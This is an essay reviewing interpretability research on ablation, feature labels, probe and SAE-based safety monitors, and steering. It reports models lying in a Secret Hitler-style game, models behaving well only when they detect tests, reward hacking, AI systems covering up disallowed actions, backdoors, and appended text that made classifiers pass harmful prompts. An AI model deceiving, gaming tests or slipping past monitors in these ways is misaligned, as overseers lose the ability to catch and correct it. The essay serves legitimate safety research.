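Ablation requires a separate run of the model for each unit on each prompt. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so testing each one alone on 100 prompts takes about 46 million runs. The results apply to the behaviour those prompts bring out, so testing a different behaviour takes new prompts and another 46 million runs, whereas a label only has to be written once.

Testing pairs is out of reach. The number of pairs is

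458,752 × 458,751 / 2 ≈ 1.05 × 10¹¹

and 100 prompts for each would take about 10¹³ runs. A cluster that managed a thousand runs a second would finish the single neurons in 13 hours and the pairs in more than 300 years.

Testing every subset of neurons is possible only within a small group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests every subset of neurons within communities of seven to nine, which handle tasks such as adding the plural "-s". Nine neurons have 512 subsets, so 100 prompts take about 51,000 runs. Researchers have to find the nine neurons first, but they can narrow the search by testing in stages or using approximations that take less compute.

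The Neuron Persona Library, which appeared in October 2026, is an example of what a full sweep can cover. Its "Who are you?" experiment covered all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B in both directions. The experimenters didn't multiply a neuron's activation. They added its output vector w directly to the residual stream h:

h → h ± α × r × w/|w|

Here r is the typical size of the residual stream at that layer, and α started at 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, they retried with 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Including retries, the 884,736 combinations of neuron and direction took 1,891,603 replies. In 34,220 of them, or about 4% of the combinations, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI.

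Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the experimenters varied only which prompts were processed together. The clear personas were more stable, and 536 of the 580 the experimenters rechecked appeared again. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified the replies, and no person has checked its classifications.

The sweep was feasible because it used a single prompt. A hundred prompts would take about 190 million replies of up to 160 tokens each. The sweep also can't replace ablation, because even its weakest push was half the size of the whole residual stream, probably far more than one neuron ever contributes. Switching off the neuron that produced "I am a smallpox virus" when pushed might therefore have no effect on ordinary answers.

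### Backups

Single ablations can miss a unit that matters because another part of the model does the same job. Suppose that an answer depends on two units through

y = max(a, b)

and both are at 1. Zeroing a leaves y at 1, and so does zeroing b, but zeroing both reduces y to 0. A team that tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

GPT-2 small behaves a little like this when it completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, the "name movers", help it write "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact model scores "Mary" 2.57 above "John", and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, although the model's weights don't change. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does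 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed:

growth = effect with name movers removed − effect in the intact model

In the example with two units, b's effect rises from 0 to 1 once a is removed, so its growth is 1. Ranking GPT-2's heads by growth identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablations. This takes far less computation than testing all pairs, since it needs only a second sweep. But the researcher must already know which units to remove first. When Gong and colleagues first removed random sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40.

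Kousar and Zia found an even larger gap in MambaVision, where removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. Cirillo and colleagues swapped activations in a sound classifier to see which parts could change its answer from "rain" to "vacuum cleaner". Swapping any one of the first three feed-forward blocks was enough. Someone who tested only the first block might have made the opposite mistake and concluded that it alone was responsible. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which swapping any single component is enough to change the answer, but ablating any single one makes no difference.

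Swapping in both directions reveals some of these cases. In the two-unit example, suppose both units are at 0 on a second prompt. Putting a's value from the second prompt into the first run changes nothing, because b is still at 1, but putting a's value from the first prompt into the second run raises y from 0 to 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that the two directions can rank a model's attention heads very differently. The rank correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only between singular and plural, but 0.15 for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 medium. The gap between the directions tends to grow with the distance between the two activations, so similar prompts give more consistent results. Neither direction is always right, because if the task needs two heads at once, restoring just one does nothing.

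### States the model never reaches

Ablation can also do damage beyond the loss of the unit's information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information about the prompt, from spoofing, in which the replacement value passes misleading information to later layers. For example, if a unit's value is normally between 5 and 10, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they have never received, and it may affect them like a strong signal of something else.

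To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced each component's output. No constant carries information about the prompt, so any extra damage from zero ablation must come from spoofing. On prompts like the one about Mary and John, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, 33.0% as much as the average activation, and 17.7% as much as an activation from a random prompt. These results suggest that much of the damage in ablation studies has come from spoofing, and that the average causes the least spoofing of the usual replacements. But the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and the figures could be quite different for single neurons. Finding the best constant takes a small training run for each component and task, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

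Swapping in a natural activation doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because it may not fit with the other activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that two neurons' activations always lie within a circle of radius r around zero, and are (r, 0) on one prompt and (0, r) on another. Swapping the first neuron's value from the first prompt into the second gives (r, r), which is √2 × r from the centre and so outside the circle. The same can happen with almost any shape. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it could also produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model never normally uses.

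Researchers can't easily measure how often that happens, because nobody knows the right route in a real model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could become active during an intervention. Checking how far an intervention had moved the activations from natural ones barely helped identify which successes relied on a planted pathway, and on one task it did worse than guessing.

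In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons being outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, a search trained to flip the model's answer without using the directions the model mainly uses relied on such abnormal activity in about 30% of its successes on a grammar task. The danger therefore seems greatest when an optimiser chooses the intervention, and small for ordinary swaps. But the check can miss a pathway in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

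### Every ablation is a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair and the choice of replacement value are parts of the same problem. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the other statement in the pair removed between 53% and 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer.

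The researchers put all replacements on one scale. If a core neuron's activation is a(x) on the statement shown and a(x′) on its opposite, m is their midpoint and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), then replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged, at 0 it no longer favours either verdict, and at −1 it takes the value it has for the opposite statement. The following example uses a neuron with an average activation of 1.8 and two pairs of statements, with the true statement from each pair shown.

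| Replacement | Dose if true gives 3 and false gives 1 | Dose if true gives 2.1 and false gives 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Swap | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | −0.2 | −2 |
| Zero | −2 | −20 |

In the first pair, zeroing the neuron gives the model a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement does, rather than removing the neuron's signal. In the second pair, the same operation is ten times as strong, because the neuron hardly distinguishes the two statements. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but its dose for a single pair reached 5.1 in the experiments. With activations from random prompts in a balanced set, the dose is about equally likely to be 1 or −1. With each of these methods, the dose therefore depends on the data, and the experimenter doesn't set it.

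Ahmad and colleagues next measured how other units responded. They chose candidates from the weights alone, by looking for units whose output vectors promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie". For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution E of a typical unit to the correct verdict followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes regardless of the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. If γ is negative, the unit counteracts the core. With own = 0 and γ = −1, the unit takes 1 away from the correct verdict in the intact model. When an experimenter removes the core's signal, λ falls to 0 and the unit no longer subtracts anything. The unit appears to compensate for the missing core, but it has only stopped counteracting it. If the core had been adding 5, removing it would reduce the total by only 4.

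Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, which reinforce the core. The researchers fitted each line at three doses and tested it at two new doses between them, where the typical error was 9% of the unit's range. One counterweight in Gemma went from opposing the correct verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 as they pushed the core further from its normal value. The alignment between the core's output vector and a unit's input weights also predicted fairly well how strongly the unit would respond, but not whether it would be a counterweight or a relay.

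An explainer that reads output vectors, as VocabProj does, would probably label many of these units with words about truth or falsehood. The labels would describe the vocabulary accurately, but most of the units push the model away from the correct verdict in response to the core. Someone who collected the units to make a model more truthful would have to intervene on them to find out which to turn up and which to turn down, because the labels would not show this.

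The evidence that this explains self-repair in general is weaker. The main experiments covered one task and one answer token, and the candidates were units with clear vocabularies. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that the researchers could test followed the law, and all seven acted as counterweights. The line also bends at larger doses, which zero ablation often reaches. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some backups elsewhere may have no effect until something else fails.

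*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) partly supports the idea of released opposition with results from Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve earlier text, one at a time, the heads that suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it, which fits the idea. But the backup heads also responded more strongly, and removing only their direct input from the missing heads didn't reproduce this increase. A model may well have both heads that oppose other heads and heads that back them up.

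The distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether to switch off a unit, since they will get the net change. It matters more to someone using ablation to work out what the unit was contributing. In either case, ablation is better evidence of what a unit changes than a label is, because it measures a change in the model itself. An effect that clearly exceeds those of matched random masks, and appears with more than one kind of replacement, is strong evidence that the model uses the unit on prompts like those tested. Finding no effect is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the unit, because ablating a unit with a good backup also shows no effect.

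## Are labels good enough to run monitors and alerts?

How well a unit works as a monitor depends on how often it is active on the requests the monitor should catch and how often it is active on everything else, much more than on its ablation effect. The rarity of harmful requests also matters, more than most people expect.

### Ten thousand false alerts

If π is the share of requests that are harmful, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, then

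share of alerts that are true = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a company handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The best-labelled GPT-2 neurons were active on 64% of the texts that fitted their labels, so assume a monitor catches 64% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would catch 64 harmful requests and raise 9,999 false alerts, so about one alert in 157 would be true. A reviewer who spent a minute on each alert would need 168 hours to get through one day's alerts. For half of the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.006%.

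An engineer who wants to catch the other 36 requests might search the labels again and add another feature. If its label is wrong and the feature is actually active on, say, chemistry homework, which makes up 0.5% of traffic, the monitor raises about 5,000 more alerts and catches nothing new, so only one alert in 235 is true. Even with correct labels, false alarms add up, because covering a concept takes many features and each one adds its own. Twenty features that are each active on 0.1% of harmless requests could together raise alerts on 2% of them.

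This kind of mistake is easy to find. When almost all requests are harmless, the share of traffic that activates a feature nearly equals its false alarm rate. The engineer can run the new feature on a day's requests, see 5,000 alerts and remove it, without any labelled examples. The same check can't show that a feature misses harmful requests, because missed requests produce no alerts.

Ten thousand false alerts also matter less if a program screens them first. Suppose a language model checks every flagged request and passes on 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, people receive about 58 true alerts and 100 false ones. The language model checks only 1% of the traffic, which makes it affordable. A crude monitor can therefore be a useful first filter, although the second check can't recover the 36 harmful requests that the monitor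 missed.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require several signals at once. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that looks for activation patterns with names such as "create content" and "personal information". Security teams would combine these elements into logical rules, for example to detect phishing, and share them as they already share malware detection rules. Suppose two elements are each active on 90% of phishing requests and 5% of other requests. If they are independent, a rule that requires both catches 81% of the phishing with a false alarm rate of 0.25%, while a rule that accepts either catches 99% with a false alarm rate of 9.75%. Real elements will be active together more often than this. Rule writers also rely on the elements' names, and if one element has a misleading name and isn't active on phishing,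 the stricter rule won't catch any phishing.

### Lies without the deception features

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features with labels about deception are active when a model lies. The test adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which each player secretly belongs to the Liberal or Fascist team. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, gives it an invented history of the game and makes it the hidden leader of the Fascists. In round six, the other players demand to know which team it is on. A rule forbids lying, but nothing enforces it. The model will probably lose if it admits its role, but it may win if it claims to be a Liberal.

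All 38 models the researchers tested lied at least once. Gemma 2, for example, called itself a Liberal and said it shared the other players' commitment to open government. Models also lied in versions of the game without political names, such as one between Snails and Slugs.

The researchers then looked at features from GemmaScope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Features with the labels "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. They were also inactive in selected examples from an older experiment in which a simulated trader concealed insider trading. Only one of the expected features, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. It might work as a monitor for this game, but a game about secret roles could activate it even when the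 model answers honestly, so it would need to be tested on honest answers as well as lies.

The features labeled as deception should have been active during the game even if they tracked only the subject of deception. Their labels come from texts that activate them, and a game full of hidden loyalties and false claims is a text about deception. Their inactivity is therefore evidence against the labels, even if the model, which was instructed to win, represented its answer as a good move instead of a deception. A feature for lying to a real user could still exist.

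DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with a dashboard from Goodfire. They tried more than 100 features with labels related to deception, turning them down as far as the dashboard allowed. The model, whose secret role was Slugmaster, still said "I am a Snail." Turning up the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" didn't stop the lies either, and changing features related to identity often reduced the output to repetitive loops.

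Steering did work on some features, since the same dashboard could stop the model from mentioning bananas. But bananas are easier to suppress, because a model can't discuss them without using a small set of words. "I am a Snail" contains no deceptive words and is a lie only because of something earlier in the prompt. The labels may be wrong, or other features may have produced the same behavior when the researchers suppressed the labeled ones. In either case, nobody could have used the labels to make this model honest.

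The last experiment ignored the labels. The researchers wrote 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted a Llama 70B model's responses by whether it made the trade, found a trade without making it, or did neither, which they counted as a refusal. They then ranked about 65,000 features by

| average activation when the model traded − average activation when it refused |

In plots of the activations, responses that made the trade grouped separately from refusals. The researchers conclude that unlabelled activations contain a signal that the deception labels missed.

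That conclusion needs a stricter test. With 65,000 features and 149 prompts, about 65 features would differ by an amount that chance produces once in a thousand tries, even if no feature had anything to do with the decision. A plot of the features with the largest differences will then show a clear pattern in the same responses that the researchers used to choose them. The top features had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", which suggests that they separated text containing a trade from text without one, as a keyword search could. To show that the activations reveal a willingness to break the law, someone would have to use them to predict the choice on new prompts, before the model wrote anything about a trade.

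The evidence from the game is also thin. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and left out error bars because they had too few trials for useful ones. They lost some records when a hosting site closed, and they call their findings preliminary. In the main text, they describe the deception features as dormant in "most" lies, which is too vague to use in the formula for alerts. Still, a few clear misses are enough to refute the assumption that a feature labelled "deception" will be active whenever a model deceives someone. Those misses don't justify calling current safety tools "blind", as the paper's subtitle does.

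### Neurons as ready-made detectors

Labels did better in Shone and Dunlap's experiments of November 2026, which used individual neurons of open models to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and the words that the J-lens associates with their outputs. Choosing neurons this way requires no training and no labelled examples of harmful text. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

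A monitor chosen by labels should at least beat keyword search, which takes almost no compute and doesn't need access to the model's activations. Beating it suggests that the neurons respond to more than a few alarming words. This result can't be credited entirely to the labels, because the selection also used the passages and the neurons' outputs. A ranking of methods also doesn't show whether the neurons are good enough for a particular service, which depends on the false alarm rate in that service's traffic.

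This is the best evidence in favour of labels for a team that has no labelled examples. Labels seem to add little once a team has such examples. In the GPT-2 experiments, a probe on neurons with similar labels did only slightly better than one on random neurons from the same layer.

### Trained probes and single features

A trained probe doesn't use descriptions at all. The most common kind takes the model's raw activations x at one layer and calculates

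probability of harm = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the probe gives harmful examples high probabilities and harmless ones low probabilities. The probe needs only one multiplication for each number in x, so running it takes very little compute compared with running the model. A monitor on one SAE feature is much more restricted, because it can use only a direction that the SAE happens to have learned, and the engineer can adjust only the threshold.

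In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two on detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, whether or not the model refused. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, texts meant to get past a model's safeguards, to some of the harmful requests. They also put alarming text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the text's words. The final test used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms.

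The trained probe's AUC was 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single features from the original SAEs were much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Small groups of up to about 20 features did nearly as well as the probe on data like the training set, but clearly worse on the new data. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought a classifier built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

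This experiment gave features a better chance than a search through labels would. The researchers used the labelled examples to find the best features, so a feature chosen by its label could do no better on those examples. Better labels therefore wouldn't have closed the gap.

The SAE causes part of the problem. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations had an AUC 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations, but less than 0.001 lower on the training data. The reconstruction must have left out information that helped with unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the gap on the new data only to 0.039. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE learns accidental patterns as readily as meaningful ones.

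*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, an undated project page, found the same ranking on four models. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* gives these AUCs for probes on raw activations and probes on SAE features:

| Model | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

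A monitor with a high AUC can still cause many wasted reviews. AUC is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so 1 − AUC is the average share of harmless requests that score above a harmful one. Out of a million harmless requests, an average of about 51,000 would score above a harmful one at an AUC of 0.949, and 288,000 would at 0.712. Even at the 0.999 from Google DeepMind, about 1,000 would. These figures assume that ordinary traffic is as hard to classify as the test data, though much of it is probably easier.

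In a piece about detecting personal information, Goodfire objected that earlier comparisons mostly used clean labelled data that closely resembled the test data, which may understate how useful features are in practice. The objection applies only partly to Google DeepMind's experiment, which used clean labelled data but included new jailbreaks and datasets to make the test differ from the training.

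Classifiers trained on SAE features have sometimes outperformed those trained on raw activations when the data was unfamiliar. At Anthropic in 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained both kinds to recognise harmful prompts about bioweapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). When they translated the test prompts into other languages or encoded them, the classifier on features had an AUC of 0.96 and the one on raw activations 0.90. They had trained the SAE on extra biology text and used each feature's maximum over the prompt. On prompts written by people, however, the classifier on raw activations did slightly better. The researchers asked readers to treat the findings like early results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

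They also built a small decision tree. Its simplified version checks whether a prompt mentions dangerous pathogens, how to turn something into an aerosol and how to keep a pathogen viable. A readable monitor like this is appealing because anyone can follow why it raised an alert and argue with the reasoning, but the tree was less accurate than the ordinary classifiers. The jailbreak project proposes a compromise called InterpGuard, which uses a probe on raw activations to raise the alert and SAE features to explain it. A wrong label would then mislead the reviewer about the reason for an alert but wouldn't change which requests get one.

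### Good scores on the wrong examples

Probes learn whatever separates their training examples, which may not be the danger itself. A recent example is *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026), in which researchers trained probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, both containing alarming words. On that set, the probes for four models had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73, so the activations contained information beyond the words.

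*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports AUCs of only 0.67 to 0.84 for its probes on OR-Bench, an independently built set of differently constructed prompts. The text classifier scored 0.64, so the weakest probe was barely better. At the natural threshold, an estimated probability of harm of one half, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts when applied to models distilled from a stronger one.

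Suppose 10,000 of the million daily requests are harmless but sound alarming, because they come from nurses, crime writers or people worried about something they have swallowed. A probe that flags 35% of them raises 3,500 false alerts from this group alone. Raising the threshold would reduce that number but also lower the hit rate. A feature labelled "poisons" would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because if the label is correct, the feature should activate on all of these requests.

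Reading SAE features can reveal what a probe has learned by accident. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating their two original datasets responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by treating questions as safe. They corrected this and several formatting differences before the main comparison, so the winning probe's success is partly due to the SAE. They think other methods would have found the problem too.

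In the bioweapons study, the suspicious feature was active on instructions for academic formatting, and the classifier treated it as a sign that a prompt was harmless. Bricken and colleagues took 300 harmful prompts and added each of three endings that activated the feature, such as a request for an abstract of up to 150 words with keywords. The feature-based classifier and the raw-activation classifier both classified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. The researchers had also looked for weaknesses by examining the raw-activation classifier's largest weights, but the endings they found that way, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were far less effective.

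Several of the synthetic datasets contained the formatting pattern, so a good score on held-out examples from them wouldn't have exposed it. In both studies the researchers read the texts that activated a feature, and in the bioweapons case they then tested how the feature affected the classifier. They used the description to look for faults in the monitor and didn't have to rely on it once they had the test result.

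### Does a monitor need a true label?

If a team has good labelled data, it can measure h and f directly. The formula for alerts includes neither the label nor the unit's effect on the output, so a feature labelled "furniture" that is active on 95% of bomb recipes and almost nothing else would make a good monitor, though its name might confuse reviewers until they changed it.

The direction doesn't need to control the behaviour either. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They steered along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect models with backdoors, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't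 know the trigger. The failure of steering doesn't make the direction less useful for detection.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this way of thinking a general policy in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should judge a method by whether it succeeds at a concrete task that stands in for the real goal. The team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, but found it hard to say what a given improvement was good for. It learned more from tasks like detecting harmful intent. The team still considers SAEs powerful for finding things nobody was looking for. But when researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset and trying simple methods first.

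For ordinary misuse, this seems right. Companies can collect thousands of requests for phishing emails or malware, and the necessary sample sizes are manageable. If a monitor catches 64 of 100 harmful examples, it probably catches between 54% and 73% of requests of that kind. If it raises no alerts on 30,000 harmless requests, the team can be 95% confident that it falsely flags fewer than one in 10,000 such requests. Spending money on examples will usually improve the monitor more than spending it on better labels.

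### Dangers without examples

The argument assumes that the examples resemble the danger, but for some dangers nobody has real examples. A company may want an alert if its model starts to mislead its developers over weeks of work, but it can only test the monitor on substitutes, such as role-played lies, invented transcripts or models trained to misbehave. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* itself warns that a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks it should lie would do very well on a benchmark of these substitutes but miss strategic deception.

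Models that recognise tests make good examples even harder to get. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, because the model often noticed that it was being tested and behaved well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when researchers steered the model away from this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. A team that planned to validate a monitor on misbehaviour from the original tests would have had no examples to use.

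*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more broadly to judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. The objection is strongest for monitors, because a metric can only measure how well a monitor catches cases that someone was able to put in the dataset. An accurate account of how a model deceives people could, in principle, help developers build a monitor for cases that nobody has seen.

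Current labels are not such an account. When a team has no examples, a label does give it a starting point, which the neuron detectors show can be better than a keyword. But without examples, the team also can't check whether the label is right. *The Secret Agenda* tested deception features on a very easy substitute for such examples, an outright lie in a game, and most of them failed. Because validation is weak, there is reason to distrust all monitors for rare dangers, including those chosen by label.

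It also limits what a team can learn from a day without alerts. If the odds that a conversation is deceptive were O before the monitor read it, the odds after it raises no alert are

O × (1 − h) / (1 − f)

If a monitor catches 64% of deception (h = 0.64) and has a 1% false alarm rate (f = 0.01), the absence of an alert lowers a 1% chance of deception to about 0.4%. If h is 0.05, the chance falls only to 0.96%. A team that doesn't know h can't tell from the absence of alerts which figure applies. The false alarm rate is easy to measure but barely affects the result.

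A team can reduce its uncertainty by making several kinds of substitute, training on some and testing on the others. It should pay more attention to the worst result than to the average. If a monitor recognises lies in games, false reports about code and concealed trades, the team has more reason to expect it to recognise a new kind of lie than if it had been tested only once. The drop from XSTest to OR-Bench shows how much results can change on a second dataset, even for prompts on a familiar subject.

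### Reasoning that models don't write down

Until recently, developers could rely on reading what models wrote. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can check it for signs of trouble. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that Anthropic no longer wants to depend on this because, as models become more capable, more of their thinking may take place in the activations without appearing in words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

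Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Claude and other systems have also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic wants to catch such misaligned behaviour as it happens. These risks don't make labels more accurate, but they make it more dangerous to have no internal monitor, which may tempt developers to use whatever they can build quickly.

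The alternative to labels can also be quick to build. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating, for instance by exploiting a bug in the grader. The researchers wrote simple synthetic examples of code and calculated

d = average activation with reward hacking − average activation without it

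A monitor can measure how strongly the direction d is present while a model works. To check what d represents, the researchers searched internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a machine-learning system that hid information to cheat. The researchers used this explanation to check a detector they already had, whereas a label search would have started with the explanation.

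Goodfire reports that the probes work well beyond the synthetic examples and catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three open models and three benchmarks, but its definition seems broad, since its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions. Rates this high are also unusually favourable to a monitor, because when at least half of all attempts involve cheating, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% would raise few false alerts.

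Probes are also harder to train when a model doesn't write down its reasoning. People often decide whether to label an example "deceptive" by reading what the model wrote about its intentions. If a model reports a false test result without writing any reasoning, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether it lied or made a mistake. A probe trained on such examples may learn to detect false statements in general, so whoever investigates an alert would still have to determine whether the model intended to deceive.

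## Are labels good enough to choose what to switch off or steer?

An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour by label searches for a word such as "refusal" or "toxic", collects the matching features and changes their activations. If h is the residual stream, f a feature's activation and d its direction, the two basic operations are

switching off: h → h − f × d

steering: h → h + α × d

Switching a feature off removes only what it was adding, so nothing changes on tokens where the feature is inactive. Steering adds the feature's direction at a chosen strength whether or not the feature is active. An ordinary label describes when the feature is active, but the effect of either operation depends on what later layers do with that direction.

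Choosing features by their labels can fail in two ways. Changing the features may not affect the target behaviour, as when turning down features labelled "deception" didn't stop a Llama model from lying. It may also change something else, for instance if steering with a "refusal" feature makes the model refuse harmless requests. A team will notice the first failure as soon as it tests the target behaviour, but it will notice the second only if it happens to test for that side effect.

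### Steering by label on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measures how well different methods make a model write about a given concept. The concepts are Neuronpedia labels, 500 for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The researchers steered the feature that each label belonged to while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F):

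score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 on the other ratings scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0, so a helpful answer that ignores the concept scores 0, as does the word "hair" repeated forty times. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

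Steering with features chosen by their labels averaged 0.165 out of 2, and all three alternatives scored higher. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, averaged 0.615. DiffMean, which steers along the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept, averaged 0.239.

Wu and colleagues then chose features without relying on their labels. For each concept, they used 144 labelled examples to find the feature that detected it best. These features were far better detectors, with an average AUC of 0.917 instead of 0.695, but their steering score was 0.157, slightly lower than before. Wu and colleagues still partly blame the labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

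### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many features can't steer at all and that researchers should remove them first. To find these features, they start with the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most, using the same calculation as VocabProj. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among the 20:

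input score = activating tokens that are in the top 20 / all activating tokens

For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly while the model reads "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P(amplified) − P(normal)

The first factor is close to 1 for any highly ranked token, so the score is roughly the probability that the model gives to one of the feature's own words when the feature is amplified. Computing the score takes one short run of the model and no examples of the concept.

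Two features in Gemma 2 show how far a feature's input and output scores can differ. One in layer 8 is active on "primary" and also promotes it, which gives it an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered it at medium strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a teacher, and at high strength it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Steering it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. An explainer that read only the activating texts would probably give the first feature a clear label and have no reason to mention hair in the label of the second.

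Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. Among 6,800 randomly chosen features from the two Gemma models, most had one score near zero. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, while features in the layers between tended to score low on both. Even features that score high on both can be hard to steer with. Steering with one feature that is active on and promotes "contact" made the model write about lenses, because the feature also promotes words that often follow "contact".

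Dropping every feature with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The full set of features had produced 0.5 to 0.6 of their own top words per continuation of up to 20 tokens, and the remaining features produced about 0.4 more. Removing the same number of features at random made no real difference. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both count the same 20 words.

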